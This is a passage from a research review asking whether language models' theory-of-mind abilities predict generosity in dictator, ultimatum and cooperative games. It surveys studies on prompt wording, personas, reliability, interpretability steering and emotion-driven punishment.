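A better reply is that the fault lies with the old story tests, and that newer, interactive tests may predict behaviour in other games where story tests do not. A model can do well in the word game only if its inferences affect its choices, which story tests do not require. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results suggest that more capable models can act on their inferences, at least when the prompt makes clear what each player knows. Rocca and colleagues also doubt that training on stories will teach models to do this, and recommend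 training them in games they can win only by taking another player's perspective.

This reply is plausible for cooperation. Players who need each other to win have a strong reason to use what they know, and a model that does so in one cooperative game may well do so in another. But none of the three studies had the models divide money, so their results cannot show that the skill extends to generosity.

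A high score in an interactive test may also fail to predict generosity, because a player can score well by misleading its partner, as in the game with the two boxes. Under Riemer and colleagues' formula, a selfish player can even score better than a generous one. If "reward" means the money a player keeps, a dictator who gives away half of the $10 has a regret of 5, and one who gives nothing has a regret of 0.

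## How much the wording of the prompt changes what a model gives

Test scores can predict how much a model gives only if the model has a fairly steady tendency to give. A researcher could find DeepSeek-R1 about as generous as people with Li and Shirado's instructions, or almost completely selfish with those of Polachek and colleagues.

Several teams have studied how wording affects giving by keeping the rules of a game the same and changing the text around them. Some changes, such as saying that the recipient is a friend, give a player a reason to act differently, while others, such as printing the instructions in capital letters, do not.

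### Who the model is told to be

The most obvious way to make a model generous is to tell it that it is a generous person. Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, tried this with three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023. Each game began with one of 15 persona prompts, divided into five groups of three. One of the altruistic prompts described "a selfless philanthropist", and one of the competitive prompts described "a ruthless equities trader". The control prompts either were blank or called the model a helpful assistant or a participant in a psychology experiment.

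In the dictator game, the altruistic personas averaged 0.44 on a generosity scale from 0 to 1, the cooperative ones 0.38, the control group 0.18, the selfish ones 0.05 and the competitive ones 0.03. These differences are large, but the instructions also told the model to make "decisions that are consistent with the role outlined earlier". The experiment shows that GPT-3.5 could match a choice to a description of a person, but it gives little evidence of how generous the model is without a role. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a smaller change of the same kind, adding only the word "generous" or "selfish" to the prompt.

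Personas that don't mention generosity have weaker and less consistent effects. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (2024, published in *Voluntas* in 2026), Ma had GPT-4o and nine open models each play 10,000 dictator games. For every game, a program drew a random persona with details such as age, sex, education, income and occupation, plus one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. Both players started with the same amount of money, and the dictator received an extra sum to share.

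GPT-4o's gifts had no significant relationship with any of the nine traits in Ma's summary. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, matched the human pattern on seven of the eight traits for which studies of people suggest a clear direction. Within the Llama 3.1 family, introverted personas gave less than extraverted ones when the largest or smallest model played them, but more when the middle-sized one did.

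In a second version, Ma asked the models to predict what a person with these traits would do, which takes theory of mind. The results were much the same. GPT-4o matched the human pattern on four of 14 factors, compared with two when it played the persona, and the two larger Llama models matched the human pattern on ten. So a model trained on a great deal of text about people could still predict poorly how their traits affect what they give.

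Changing the model's position in the game can matter more than giving it a personality. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that anyone can download. One prompt described a game between Player A and Player B and asked the model to advise Player A. Another gave a similar description but asked the model to play as Player A, and a third addressed the model directly as a participant. Each model played 120 games in all, and the shares below are calculated from the regression estimates.

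| Model | Advises Player A | Plays as Player A | Addressed directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
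| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |

An adviser has a good reason to recommend giving nothing, because the money belongs to the client. That could explain the first-column results for Scout and the two Mistral Small models, though Phi 4 and OLMo 2 recommended giving away half of the client's money. The difference between the other two columns is harder to justify, because the model decides for itself in both. Mistral Small 3.1 gave 44% as "Player A" but 16% when the prompt addressed it directly.

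Some of these models may have misunderstood the game. In this version, Player A keeps everything if Player B rejects the offer, so a rejection costs Player A nothing. But Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by saying that people commonly accept such offers, as if it were playing the ultimatum game.

Cook and colleagues also gave models detailed personas, such as a 54-year-old secretary with Southern charm and a competitive streak. They found that personas affected newer models less strongly and less reliably than changes to the context did.

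Models in everyday use also receive a system prompt, which is a set of instructions from the company or developer that comes before the user's first message. Einwiller and colleagues compared eight system prompts in the dictator game. Short ones such as "You are an assistant" made little difference, except to Mixtral. A long one from DeepSeek's chatbot made several models markedly more generous, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, while one from Claude had no significant effect. A company could therefore change how much its product gives away by editing instructions it wrote for other purposes.

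### Who receives the money

In Ma's games, the recipient was a friend, a stranger the dictator would meet after the game, or a stranger the dictator would never meet. Compared with the stranger they would never meet, six of the ten models gave significantly more to the friend and eight gave significantly more to the stranger they would meet. None gave significantly less to either. Expecting to meet the recipient affected more models than anything else Ma varied. People also give more to friends and to strangers they expect to meet.

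It is less clear that these effects show concern for the recipient. Someone who expects to meet the recipient may give more to avoid an awkward conversation. GPT-4o changed how much it gave when the prompt mentioned a future meeting, but not when it mentioned a friendship, which fits that explanation better than affection. Ma's summary records only the direction of each effect and whether it is significant, so a consistent effect may still be small.

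In a University of Chicago working paper on the ultimatum game, Araujo and Uhlig found much less agreement when they varied whether the other player was a human or an AI. They also varied whether the model played for itself or advised a human, and raised the sum in steps from $10 to $10,000. The table gives the average change in the share offered, in percentage points.

| Model | Responder is human, not AI | Model advises a human | Ten times as much money |
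|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | +27 | −13 | −5 |
| Gemma 3 | −24 | −1 | +6 |
| GPT-5 mini | +7 | −10 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 (small) | +13 | −5 | −16 |
| Llama 3.3 (large) | −2 | −72 | −6 |
| Mistral 7B | +7 | +1 | −6 |

(Changes of 2 points or less are not statistically significant.)

A proposer that understands people has a good reason to offer them more than it offers an AI, because people reject insulting offers and a program might accept anything. Theory of mind could therefore explain why the DeepSeek model offered humans 27 points more than it offered other AIs. Gemma 3 did the opposite, offering humans 24 points less.

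The changes also interact. With $10 to divide, the DeepSeek model offered another AI about 54% when it played for itself. When it advised a human, it recommended offering about 10% to an AI and 49% to another human. Testing only one of these situations would give a very misleading idea of the others.

The size of the pot, the identity of the two players and the combinations of these explain 94% of the variation in the DeepSeek model's offers, and more than 80% for Gemma 3 and both Llama models. Araujo and Uhlig reasonably describe such behaviour as predictable, but each model needs its own set of predictions. The same features explain only 29% of the variation for GPT-5 mini and 14% for Mistral.

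### The money and the description of the game

Language models can't spend money, so the money in these games is always hypothetical, though some prompts present it as real. Polachek and colleagues kept the original promise that players would receive their earnings in cash and in private, whereas Araujo and Uhlig stated only that there was $10 to distribute. Neither team ran the same prompt with and without a promise of payment, so the effect of the promise is unknown.

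The amount of money at stake has mixed effects. Most of Araujo and Uhlig's models offered a smaller share of a larger pot, but Gemma 3 offered a larger one. In Ma's dictator games, five of the ten models followed the human pattern for larger sums and three did the reverse. Cook and colleagues saw no meaningful effect in any of their models.

Polachek and colleagues also told some proposers that they already had 493 rupees. Nine of the ten models offered less when told this, with large drops for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Kimi K1.5. In Andersen's experiment, already having money made no significant difference to people's offers.

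Einwiller and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more money when the prompt used the abbreviation "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". The two terms mean the same thing, so a view of what the recipient wants or deserves could not explain the difference.

Rewording a prompt can hide the fact that a choice is about sharing. When Cook and colleagues presented the division as an exchange of currency, the models shifted towards keeping more for themselves. This fits the idea that models split evenly only if they recognise that a fairness norm applies. Phelps and Russell describe an experiment by Lorè and Heydari that changed the story around a prisoner's dilemma but kept the payoffs the same. GPT-4 always cooperated when the players were two friends trying to reach a compromise, and never did when they were company executives, industry leaders or colleagues competing for a promotion.

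Ma changed the choices as well as the wording by letting some dictators take money from the recipient. Seven of the ten models then transferred a significantly smaller share, and none transferred a larger one. People do the same, and a change in behaviour is reasonable here because giving nothing is no longer the most selfish option.

These are all single decisions. Cook and colleagues also tested models on a job search, in which the model accepts or rejects a series of offers. The models' choices were less consistent than in the dictator game, and attempts to steer them worked less well. The effect of a prompt on a $10 split may therefore not predict its effect on a longer task well.

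### Answer formats and requests for reasons

Researchers usually ask for an answer that a program can read, such as a single number, and this requirement can affect the results. Ma required each model to report its decision in a structured format and calculate both players' final sums, and kept only the games in which the arithmetic was right. The mid-sized Llama 3.1 model passed this filter in 96% of its games, but the smallest Qwen model passed in only 5%, so its results describe just those 535 games. If a model's error rate depends on how much it gives, the filter will also distort its average.

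Phelps and Russell varied details of the prompt that should not matter. They put some prompts entirely in capitals, changed the labels and order of the choices, and used "he", "she" or "they" for the partner. They combined these details at random so that no single format would determine the results. Scores within the control group had a standard deviation of 0.27, twice the gap between the control group's average and the selfish personas' average. That spread came from formatting, differences between the control prompts, differences between model versions, and chance.

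Asking models for a reason had little effect on how much they gave in Cook and colleagues' dictator game. It raised Mistral Small 3.1's gifts by about 6 percentage points, lowered Llama 4 Maverick's by about 4 and made no significant difference to the other models whose gifts varied. Li and Shirado's reasoning models all gave less than their non-reasoning counterparts. Asking a model to justify its answer may affect its giving much less than training it to work through a problem before it answers.

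### How wording weakens a prediction

Suppose a researcher tests whether models with higher theory-of-mind scores give more in the dictator game. Each model has an average share that it would give across all reasonable wordings of the game. In this invented example, these averages vary between models with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Any single wording also moves each model's giving above or below its own average, with a standard deviation of 12 points.

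Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects lasting differences between models. To calculate it, the researcher squares the standard deviations, which gives 64 for the lasting differences and 144 for the wording:

64 / (64 + 144) = 0.31

With a single wording, less than a third of the variation in giving is about the models. If she uses *k* different wordings and averages the results, the wording part shrinks to 144/*k*. With ten wordings, the reliability is

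64 / (64 + 14.4) = 0.82

and it takes 21 wordings to reach 0.90.

If two models' long-run averages are 8 points apart and the effects of wording follow a bell curve, a test with a single wording will make the less generous model look more generous about 32% of the time. Averaging over ten wordings reduces this to about 7%.

Low reliability also makes real relationships look weaker. If theory-of-mind scores have a true correlation of 0.5 with lasting generosity and are measured without error, the researcher should expect to find a correlation of 0.5 × √0.31 = 0.28 with one wording and 0.45 with ten. She might conclude from the first result that theory of mind hardly matters, although the correlation is lower than 0.5 only because her measure of generosity is unreliable.

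Running the same prompt a thousand times reduces the effect of chance, but every run has the same wording, so the reliability cannot rise above 0.31. The ten wordings also have to differ in ways that can affect how much a model gives. If all ten address the model directly, their average will not reflect the large change that Mistral Small 3.1 showed when it played as "Player A".

Prompt wording is a problem for this comparison only when it affects models differently. If a new prompt made every model give 12 points more, their order would stay the same and so would the correlation with test scores. Saying that the dictator will meet the recipient later is fairly safe when comparing models, because it changed giving in the same direction for most of Ma's models. Saying whether the other player is a human or an AI is much riskier, because it changed giving in opposite directions among Araujo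 and Uhlig's models.

The invented numbers are realistic. In Cook and colleagues' results for the three prompts, once the shifts common to all ten models are removed, the remaining effects of wording have a standard deviation of about 12 points. The lasting differences between models have a standard deviation of about 16 points, which gives a single prompt a reliability of 0.66. Much of the lasting difference comes from Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, which gave least overall. Without them, its standard deviation falls to about 9 points and the reliability to 0.36. These are rough estimates from few models and only three prompts, one of which changes the model's role as well as the wording.

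A reliable average can also be misleading. Most of Ma's models tended to give either nothing or half. A model that gives nothing under five wordings and half under the other five averages 25%, an amount it never gives.

### People respond to framing too

Sensitivity to wording doesn't rule out a lasting tendency to be generous, since people have both. In the experiments that Capraro and colleagues collected, people were far more likely to choose the altruistic option when the instructions used the verb "steal" instead of "boost". People also give different amounts to friends and strangers, and a model that gives more to a friend may be responding to a relevant difference.

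The comparison works well for changes that alter what the choice means, like these. "Steal" implies that the money belongs to someone else, and a considerate player should take that into account. The comparison works much less well for the difference between "BTC" and "Bitcoin", or for the repeated instruction to respond as a human, which raised ultimatum offers in seven of the ten models Polachek and colleagues tested.

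The human results are also averages over many people, so any unusual reactions to a verb largely cancel out in a group of several hundred. A comparison of models may include only ten or twenty, and each model's unusual reactions directly affect its score. People's individual scores have a similar weakness when each person plays only once, as the autistic children did in the sticker game. The modest links measured between theory of mind and sharing in children may therefore be weaker than the true links.

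Researchers can at least deal with the problem more easily in models than in people. Phelps and Russell point out that each game with a model is independent, so the same model can play under every condition without one game affecting the next. A person playing a tenth version of the dictator game would remember the first nine.

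## Whether a generous split is a sign of compassion

Many models give more when told that the recipient is a friend, but no model in the dictator games described so far was told that the recipient was hungry, ill or frightened. Compassion is a response to suffering, and a model that gives $5 to an unnamed "other player" has not been told of any suffering.

### Telling compassion from a fairness rule

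Suppose a dictator plays twice with $10. The first recipient is comfortable, and the second needs $8 tonight for medicine. Three players might give these invented amounts:

| Player | To the comfortable recipient | To the recipient who needs $8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always splits evenly | $5 | $5 |
| Is generous to everyone | $8 | $8 |
| Responds to need | $2 | $8 |

The third player looks the least generous in an ordinary dictator game, and we can see that she responds to need only by comparing what she gives each of the two recipients.

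A fairness rule can explain a wide range of gifts without any concern for the recipient. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes a theory in which dictators give because breaking the norm of an equal split has a psychological cost. The cost depends on how strongly a person tends to follow rules and how far she departs from half. One simple way to write this is that she chooses her gift *x* to maximise

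(10 − *x*) − *k*(5 − *x*)²

where *k* is how much she minds breaking the rule. Her best gift is 5 − 1/(2*k*), or nothing if that is negative. She gives $4 if *k* is 0.5, $3 if it is 0.25 and nothing if it is 0.1. The recipient's situation appears nowhere in the formula, and no value of *k* produces a gift above $5.

Two signs of compassion are therefore giving more to someone who is suffering and giving more than half when the need calls for it. An equal split can even be cruel when there isn't enough for everyone. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) describes an equal division that leaves each person with four units of a resource, and everybody dies. If ten people share 40 units and each needs five to survive, an unequal division can save eight of them.

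The third sign is that the player gives up something valuable of its own. Sending someone else's money to a person in need is easy, and so is giving away worthless points.

A player could still pass the first two tests by following a different rule, such as "give most to whoever needs it most". A model may have learned this rule from stories about charity, just as it may have learned to split evenly. Even so, reliably following the rule at a real cost would be considerable evidence of compassion, because researchers can observe only a model's behaviour. The test is harder if the recipient only mentions that she has skipped lunch, because the player must then use theory of mind to infer her need before it can respond.

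Models also don't seem to follow one general rule of equality. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how people and models divide goods that can't be split, such as a single painting. People tended to minimise inequality, but models rarely chose a division that everyone valued equally unless it was also envy-free, meaning that nobody would rather have another person's share. An even split of $10 in cash meets both standards, so the dictator game can't show which one a model is applying.

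### Whether models respond to need

Experiments that vary the recipient's need are hard to find. The closest may be *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* (October 2026), in which 12 models and 48 Chinese university students judged the same everyday episodes of helping. The episodes came in four versions, and participants judged them from the perspective of either the helper or the person helped.

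The models' ratings varied with how much help each situation called for as sharply as the students' ratings did, and often more sharply. They differed much less between helper and recipient. Only one model matched the students on how gratitude differs between the two, and it did not match them on the other questions. So the models could recognise need, the first component of compassion, without being equally good at taking different perspectives. However, a model that rates need accurately may not act on it.

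*Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) includes a scenario closer to an actual choice. A tired homeless person asks for help, and taking him to a shelter would take an hour and perhaps a small donation. He is in no immediate danger, and some people think he is avoiding work. A researcher could use this scenario to test compassion by keeping the hour and the donation fixed and changing only his situation, for instance by making the night freezing.

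Even in people, feelings only partly explain the response to another person's situation. In *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026), participants watched a video that told one person's story, presented data or mixed the two, and then decided how much to donate. The data upset people less than the story did, which accounted for a drop of about 9 cents in donations. The mixed video reduced donations by about 26 cents for reasons unrelated to how upset people felt.

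In an experiment published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Johnson and Obradovich had early OpenAI models play dictator games in which the recipient was another AI, the human experimenter or an anonymous charity. The most generous model shared at about the rate people do. It gave substantially less to the experimenter or the charity than to other AIs.

If concern for people in need had driven these gifts, the charity should have received more than another AI. But the models were dividing tokens, the units of text OpenAI charges for. An AI has an obvious use for tokens and a charity may not, so a considerate player might also have favoured the AI. Describing what each recipient lacked would have helped to show whether the models were responding to need.

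### What a cost could mean for a model

Johnson and Obradovich chose tokens because they wanted real incentives. Tokens are worth money, but it is unclear whether a model that gives them away loses that money the way a person would. The model will answer the next prompt just as it would have if it had kept them, unless the researcher arranges for the tokens to limit what it can do.

A separate task with no recipient tested whether the models treated tokens as worth having. The model that later gave the most usually chose the largest payoff for itself in this task. Its gifts therefore went against something it otherwise pursued, which is better evidence of a sacrifice than a number of tokens stated in a prompt. But the model may have treated the task with no recipient as a question about maximising and the later one as a question about sharing, without having any preference for tokens.

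A stricter approach is to measure what a model will give up to get something. Researchers do this with animals by making a resource harder to get and recording how hard the animal will still work for it. *The Pain Axis* (2026) adapts the method to language models. The researchers altered a model's internal activity to produce what they consider a candidate for a pain-like state, and gave the model a button that ended the state. They then offered it increasingly valuable alternatives to pressing the button.

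Before the experiment, the researchers retrained each model on 1,684 pairs of examples because the models almost always replied that an AI does not feel pain. The retraining removed these denials, but it may also have affected the models' later choices. The experiment's method could still improve the dictator game. A researcher could first measure what a model is least willing to give up, then test how much of it the model would give up for a suffering recipient.

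### Looking inside one model's decision

An even split looks the same whether it comes from a rule or from concern, so some researchers examine the computation that produces it. In the October 2026 revision of *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it to divide $100 with another player and answer with a whole number, then calculated its average gift from the probabilities it assigned to different answers.

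With no persona, the model gave 46.4%. It gave 49.1% when the prompt called it a "generous" decision maker and 22.1% when the prompt called it "selfish". The drop from no persona to "selfish" makes up about nine-tenths of the gap between the two personas. Comparing "generous" with "selfish" will therefore mostly show how selfish play differs from the model's usual, nearly even split.

As Llama processes a prompt, each of its 32 layers produces a long list of numbers. Each list mixes many signals, so its individual numbers are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the list as a combination of features, which are fixed patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea. "Sparse" means that only a few features are active at once. The autoencoders in this study had more than eight million features across all layers.

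Zhang and colleagues looked for features connected with giving. They ran the generous and selfish prompts, subtracted one set of the model's internal numbers from the other, and scored each feature by how closely it matched the difference. They repeated this with eight variations, such as $70 instead of $100 or "egoistic" instead of "selfish", and kept only features that pointed in the same direction every time. Of these, they took the 2,048 with the highest scores as candidates.

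They then recorded which candidates were active on 90 questions that called for fairly direct judgements, such as whether a film review was positive, and on 90 that called for several steps of reasoning, such as school mathematics. This gave them 327 "heuristic" features and 328 "deliberation" features, which they label System 1 and System 2.

Activation patching tests whether such features affect the answer. The researchers give the model the generous prompt but replace the chosen features' values with those from the selfish prompt. The prompt stays the same, so any change in the gift comes from the features. Patching the deliberation features lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the personas. Patching the heuristic features lowered it by 1.0 point, and patching an equally large random set of unclassified candidates lowered it by 0.6. The reverse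 swap raised giving under the selfish prompt.

Steering changes the model's activity without copying values from another run. The researchers combined the differences between the generous and selfish conditions into a single direction **f** for each layer. While the model was answering a prompt with no persona, they changed its internal state **h** to

**h** + *α***f**

A positive *α* pushes the model in the generous direction, a negative *α* in the selfish direction, and an *α* of zero has no effect. Positive steering moved gifts towards an even split, and negative steering moved them towards giving nothing.

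The same direction also changed how much Llama gave in other games. In the trust game, an investor decides how much of $100 to send to another player, who receives triple that amount and may return some of it. Llama sent 16.4% without steering, 43.2% with positive steering and 2.8% with negative steering. Contributions in the public goods game and offers in the ultimatum game also rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering. Answers to three short arithmetic puzzles hardly changed, so steering did not simply make every number larger or smaller.

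### Strategy features and sentiment features

Zhang and colleagues also classified the features by matching the ten words each one made most likely to a list of keywords. "Strategy" features promoted words about fairness, such as "split" and "equal", or about self-interest, such as "zero" and "keep". "Sentiment" features promoted words such as "sad", "guilt" and "happy". Patching the strategy features changed the gifts substantially, while patching the sentiment features had little effect.

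This fits a fairness rule better than an emotional response, and so does Llama's behavior in the ultimatum game, where positive steering raised the smallest offer it would accept as a responder. A responder who wanted to be kind to the proposer would accept less, while one who insisted on a fair division would demand more, even at the risk of leaving both players with nothing.

However, some of the strategy keywords are possible answers to the question. The fairness list contains "50", "40" and "60", and the self-interest list contains "0". A feature that makes "50" more likely will raise the gift if the model would otherwise have kept most of the money. The feature might represent a principle of fairness or just the number the model is about to write. The arithmetic puzzles can't distinguish between these, because a push towards "0" or "50" need not change an answer such as 7.

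The deliberation features have a similar problem. School mathematics was among the tasks that defined them, so some may handle numbers rather than deliberation. That possibility makes the study easier to reconcile with Li and Shirado's finding that models gave less when they reasoned first. Llama wrote out no reasoning in this study, and some of its deliberation features promoted "zero" while others promoted "split".

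The weak effect of sentiment features is also limited evidence. The prompt described another player and $100 but nothing sad, and the researchers selected features by changing one persona word, so a feature that responds to a recipient's distress would not be expected to appear. They also counted features that matched both lists as strategy, which could have hidden some emotional ones.

The keyword list also had no category for what the other player wants, needs or believes, so the study can't show whether theory of mind contributed to the gifts. To find out, a researcher could select the features that differ when the recipient is suffering rather than comfortable, and test whether changing them changes the gift. All of this evidence comes from one small model, and a larger one may reach its answer differently.

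### When emotions do change the gifts

Models of this size have internal patterns that control emotional language. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) used sparse-autoencoder features to change the emotions that Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B expressed in text. A model steered like this could express sadness without offering a more generous split.

Other experiments suggest that emotional patterns can affect decisions. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) induced emotions in models through the prompt or by adding a direction to their internal activity. Sadness raised giving in the dictator game among models that reasoned before answering, but had mixed effects among those that did not.

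The prompts may have worked because the model obeyed the user. In a gambling example from Tak and colleagues, the model reasons that the user wants it to show fear, so it avoids the gamble. Changing the model's internal activity instead gave the reasoning itself an emotional tone, and the effects across the study's tasks were smaller and less reliable. With both methods, the sadness had nothing to do with the recipient, and a sad player who gives more to someone comfortable is not showing compassion.

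The effects also differ between models. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that emotion steering shifted some small models' responses to ultimatum offers in the direction expected of people, but had weak or opposite effects in another game. In *Social Priors* (2026), stronger steering along emotion-related directions changed transfers in trust games more, though the researchers caution that they have not established that the directions represent a specific emotion in those games. These results make it unsafe to conclude from Llama's dictator game that emotional patterns never affect what models give.

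### Outrage at unfair splits

The strongest claim that emotion guides models' decisions about fairness comes from a game about punishment. In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), people and models watched one player divide 30 points with another. The division was even or favoured the first player, by as much as 20 to 10. The observer had 10 points and could give up a set number of them, from 0 to 9, to wipe out the first player's earnings. Sixty rounds covered every combination of six divisions and these ten amounts.

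The human observers were 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults. Four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) each simulated 1,017 agents, with persona prompts based on the age, gender and psychological test scores of the human participants. Before and after deciding, the humans and the agents rated emotional pleasantness and intensity from −100 to 100.

All four models reported stronger negative emotion than people did after unfair divisions and punished more often. Among these divisions, lower pleasantness ratings went with more punishment. The correlation, adjusted for price, was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3, but only −0.19 for people and −0.10 for GPT-3.5.

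The price of punishing affected the models' decisions less than people's. Liu and colleagues trained a program to predict each decision and calculated how much each piece of information contributed to the prediction. Price accounted for about 31% of the total in people and between 11% and 28% in the models. It contributed more in the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, than in the other two. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more, which neither anger nor a wish to save money easily explains.

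To test for causation, Liu and colleagues ran the game again without asking about emotions. People and models punished more when they had to rate their feelings, and the effect was larger in three models than in people. The researchers conclude that the models use emotion-like states to make decisions, and that the experiment rules out a pattern inherited from training text.

That conclusion goes too far, because the experiment shows only that asking a model about feelings changes what it does next. Once a model has written that it feels −80 about a split, punishment is the natural continuation, since people in stories who say they are furious tend to act on it. The question may also suggest that the researcher expects outrage. A separate group of people who solved simple sums on the same rating grid did not punish more, but this check involved only humans, so it can't rule out either explanation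 for models.

The models also seem to punish according to a rule. Their punishment jumped when the division changed from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high as it became more unequal, while people punished more as the unfairness grew. A recipient with 14 points is hardly worse off than one with 15, so a response to her loss should have been small at first and larger when she received only 10. Liu and colleagues similarly describe the models' behaviour as a learned rule to punish unfairness. The emotion ratings could also reflect the judgement that the division is unfair.

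The models' willingness to spend points on punishment is difficult to interpret because they never received the points. A model that spends nine of its ten points may care a great deal about fairness or treat the points as meaningless. The human stakes were also small, since ten points were worth a tenth of a yuan, yet people punished less when punishment took more points.

Even genuine outrage would differ from compassion. Punishment in this game took everything from the first player and gave nothing to the recipient, so an observer who cared only about the recipient would have had no reason to pay for it. In earlier work, people trained in compassion spent more of their own money to help the victim of an unfair dictator. Letting models either punish the dictator or make up the recipient's loss, at the same price, would show which they prioritize.

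## What a comparison across models can and cannot show

The most direct way to test whether theory of mind predicts generosity is to give the same models both theory-of-mind tests and the dictator game. No study appears to have done so. *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) collects the papers from a workshop on theory of mind and AI that received more than 60 submissions, and its table of contents lists no paper that pairs such tests with a game about giving.

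Combining one team's theory-of-mind scores with another team's data on giving in games wouldn't show whether perspective-taking predicts generosity, because the same model can look generous under one team's instructions and selfish under another's. *Theory Trace Card* (2026) points out that theory-of-mind benchmarks often rest on the assumption that a high score carries over to behaviour.

### Cooperation and social skill in the same models

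Some studies have measured something like theory of mind and something like good behaviour in the same models. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Hanabi*, had 14 models play Hanabi, a card game in which five players build stacks of cards together. Players can't see their own cards, so they rely on each other's hints. The model giving each hint wrote down its reason and how it expected the other player to interpret it. The model receiving the hint wrote down what it took the hint to mean. Another language model scored how well these statements matched.

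Models that understood hints better also scored higher in the game, with a correlation of 0.76. The correlation between game scores and predicting how the other player would interpret a hint was 0.58. With only 14 models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.76 correlation runs from about 0.38 to 0.92, so the link is probably real but its size is uncertain. There are also large exceptions. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B understood hints almost equally well (81.7 and 82.3 out of 100), but Llama scored 7.2 in the game and Qwen scored 22.9.

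Hanabi players win or lose as a group, so a selfish player has as much reason to cooperate as a kind one. The correlation is good evidence that theory of mind is associated with coordination, but it provides little evidence about generosity.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) reports an even closer link in a game where selfishness can do harm. Copies of a model shared a resource, such as a stock of fish, that recovered each month unless they took too much. The researchers recorded how many months the resource lasted, up to 12, and gave each model four short tests.

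| Test | Share of the variation in survival time it accounts for |
|---|---|
| Understanding how the simulation works | 69% |
| Calculating the safe catch when told that everyone takes the same amount | 76% |
| Calculating the safe catch from a belief about what the others will take | 82% |
| Choosing a sustainable amount when acting alone | 92% |

The third test, which involves theory of mind, accounts for 82%, but understanding the rules alone accounts for 69%, so the models that last longest may simply be the most capable ones. Eight of the 13 models in the main results let the resource collapse in less than two months on average, so the correlations mostly reflect the difference between a few strong models and the rest. Leaving fish for next month is also not clear evidence of generosity, since a selfish player who plans ahead would do the same.

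*SocialEval* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a broader benchmark that looks at social behaviour outside games. It gave 19 models questions about social skills and branching stories in which they chose what the main character would say. The models preferred kind options even when these made the character fail. Larger open models did better on the questions and at reaching the characters' goals. But some of the goals involved beating or harming someone, so a model could lose points for being considerate.

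*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to write a character's thoughts about the people in a scene, then what the character says and does. Trained annotators compared the models in pairs, judging thoughts and behaviour separately. The paper concludes that models are worse at acting than at understanding, partly because six of the ten most common themes in the annotators' comments concerned behaviour. I would treat that conclusion cautiously, because people may have more to say about what a character does than about what the character thinks. The annotators also judged whether behaviour was appropriate, which can include politely refusing to help, so a model could do well on behaviour without showing generosity.

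A clear difference between two kinds of score doesn't show that they are unrelated. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that large models scored higher than people on tests of cognitive empathy but lower on affective empathy. The models with the most cognitive empathy could still be the ones with the most affective empathy, just as the best mathematicians in a class can also be its best runners even if the whole class runs slowly.

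### Associations, claims and choices in 24 models

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) is the closest in design to the missing study. It measured altruism in three ways in 24 models from nine providers.

First, each model sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" into "self-interest" or "other-interest". Its score was the share of positive words it assigned to other-interest, plus the share of negative words it assigned to self-interest, minus 1. A model that sorted every word this way would score 1. Second, each model rated itself from 1 to 7 on 15 statements about altruism. Third, it made 51 choices between a selfish option and an altruistic one, such as relaxing on a free Saturday or helping a neighbour move. One scenario was a dictator game in which the model chose between keeping all of $10 and splitting it evenly.

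The models chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time on average, ranging from 48% to 85%. Their average self-rating for altruism was 5.65 out of 7, or 77.5% when converted to a percentage, and Andric calls the gap overconfidence. But a model that gives itself that rating hasn't claimed that it would choose the altruistic option 77.5% of the time, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

The correlation between word associations and choices was 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.57, which includes a modest negative link, no link and a strong positive one. An earlier pilot was too small to show whether models with kinder associations behave worse. Its correlation was −0.63, but with only eight models the interval ran from about −0.92 to 0.13, so the result was also compatible with no link.

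Self-ratings had a somewhat higher correlation with choices (0.36), but this was not statistically significant either.

None of the three measures tests theory of mind. A model that knows what the words mean can sort "generous" and "greedy" correctly without inferring what anyone believes or wants. The prompts also asked models to advise a friend, so the altruistic option often gave away the friend's money or free time. Andric acknowledges that this changes what the choices measure. The change can be large, as it was for several of Cook and colleagues' models.

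A researcher could replace the word-sorting task with a theory-of-mind test and the choices with a proper dictator game, but the result would still be hard to interpret for several reasons.

### How many models a study needs

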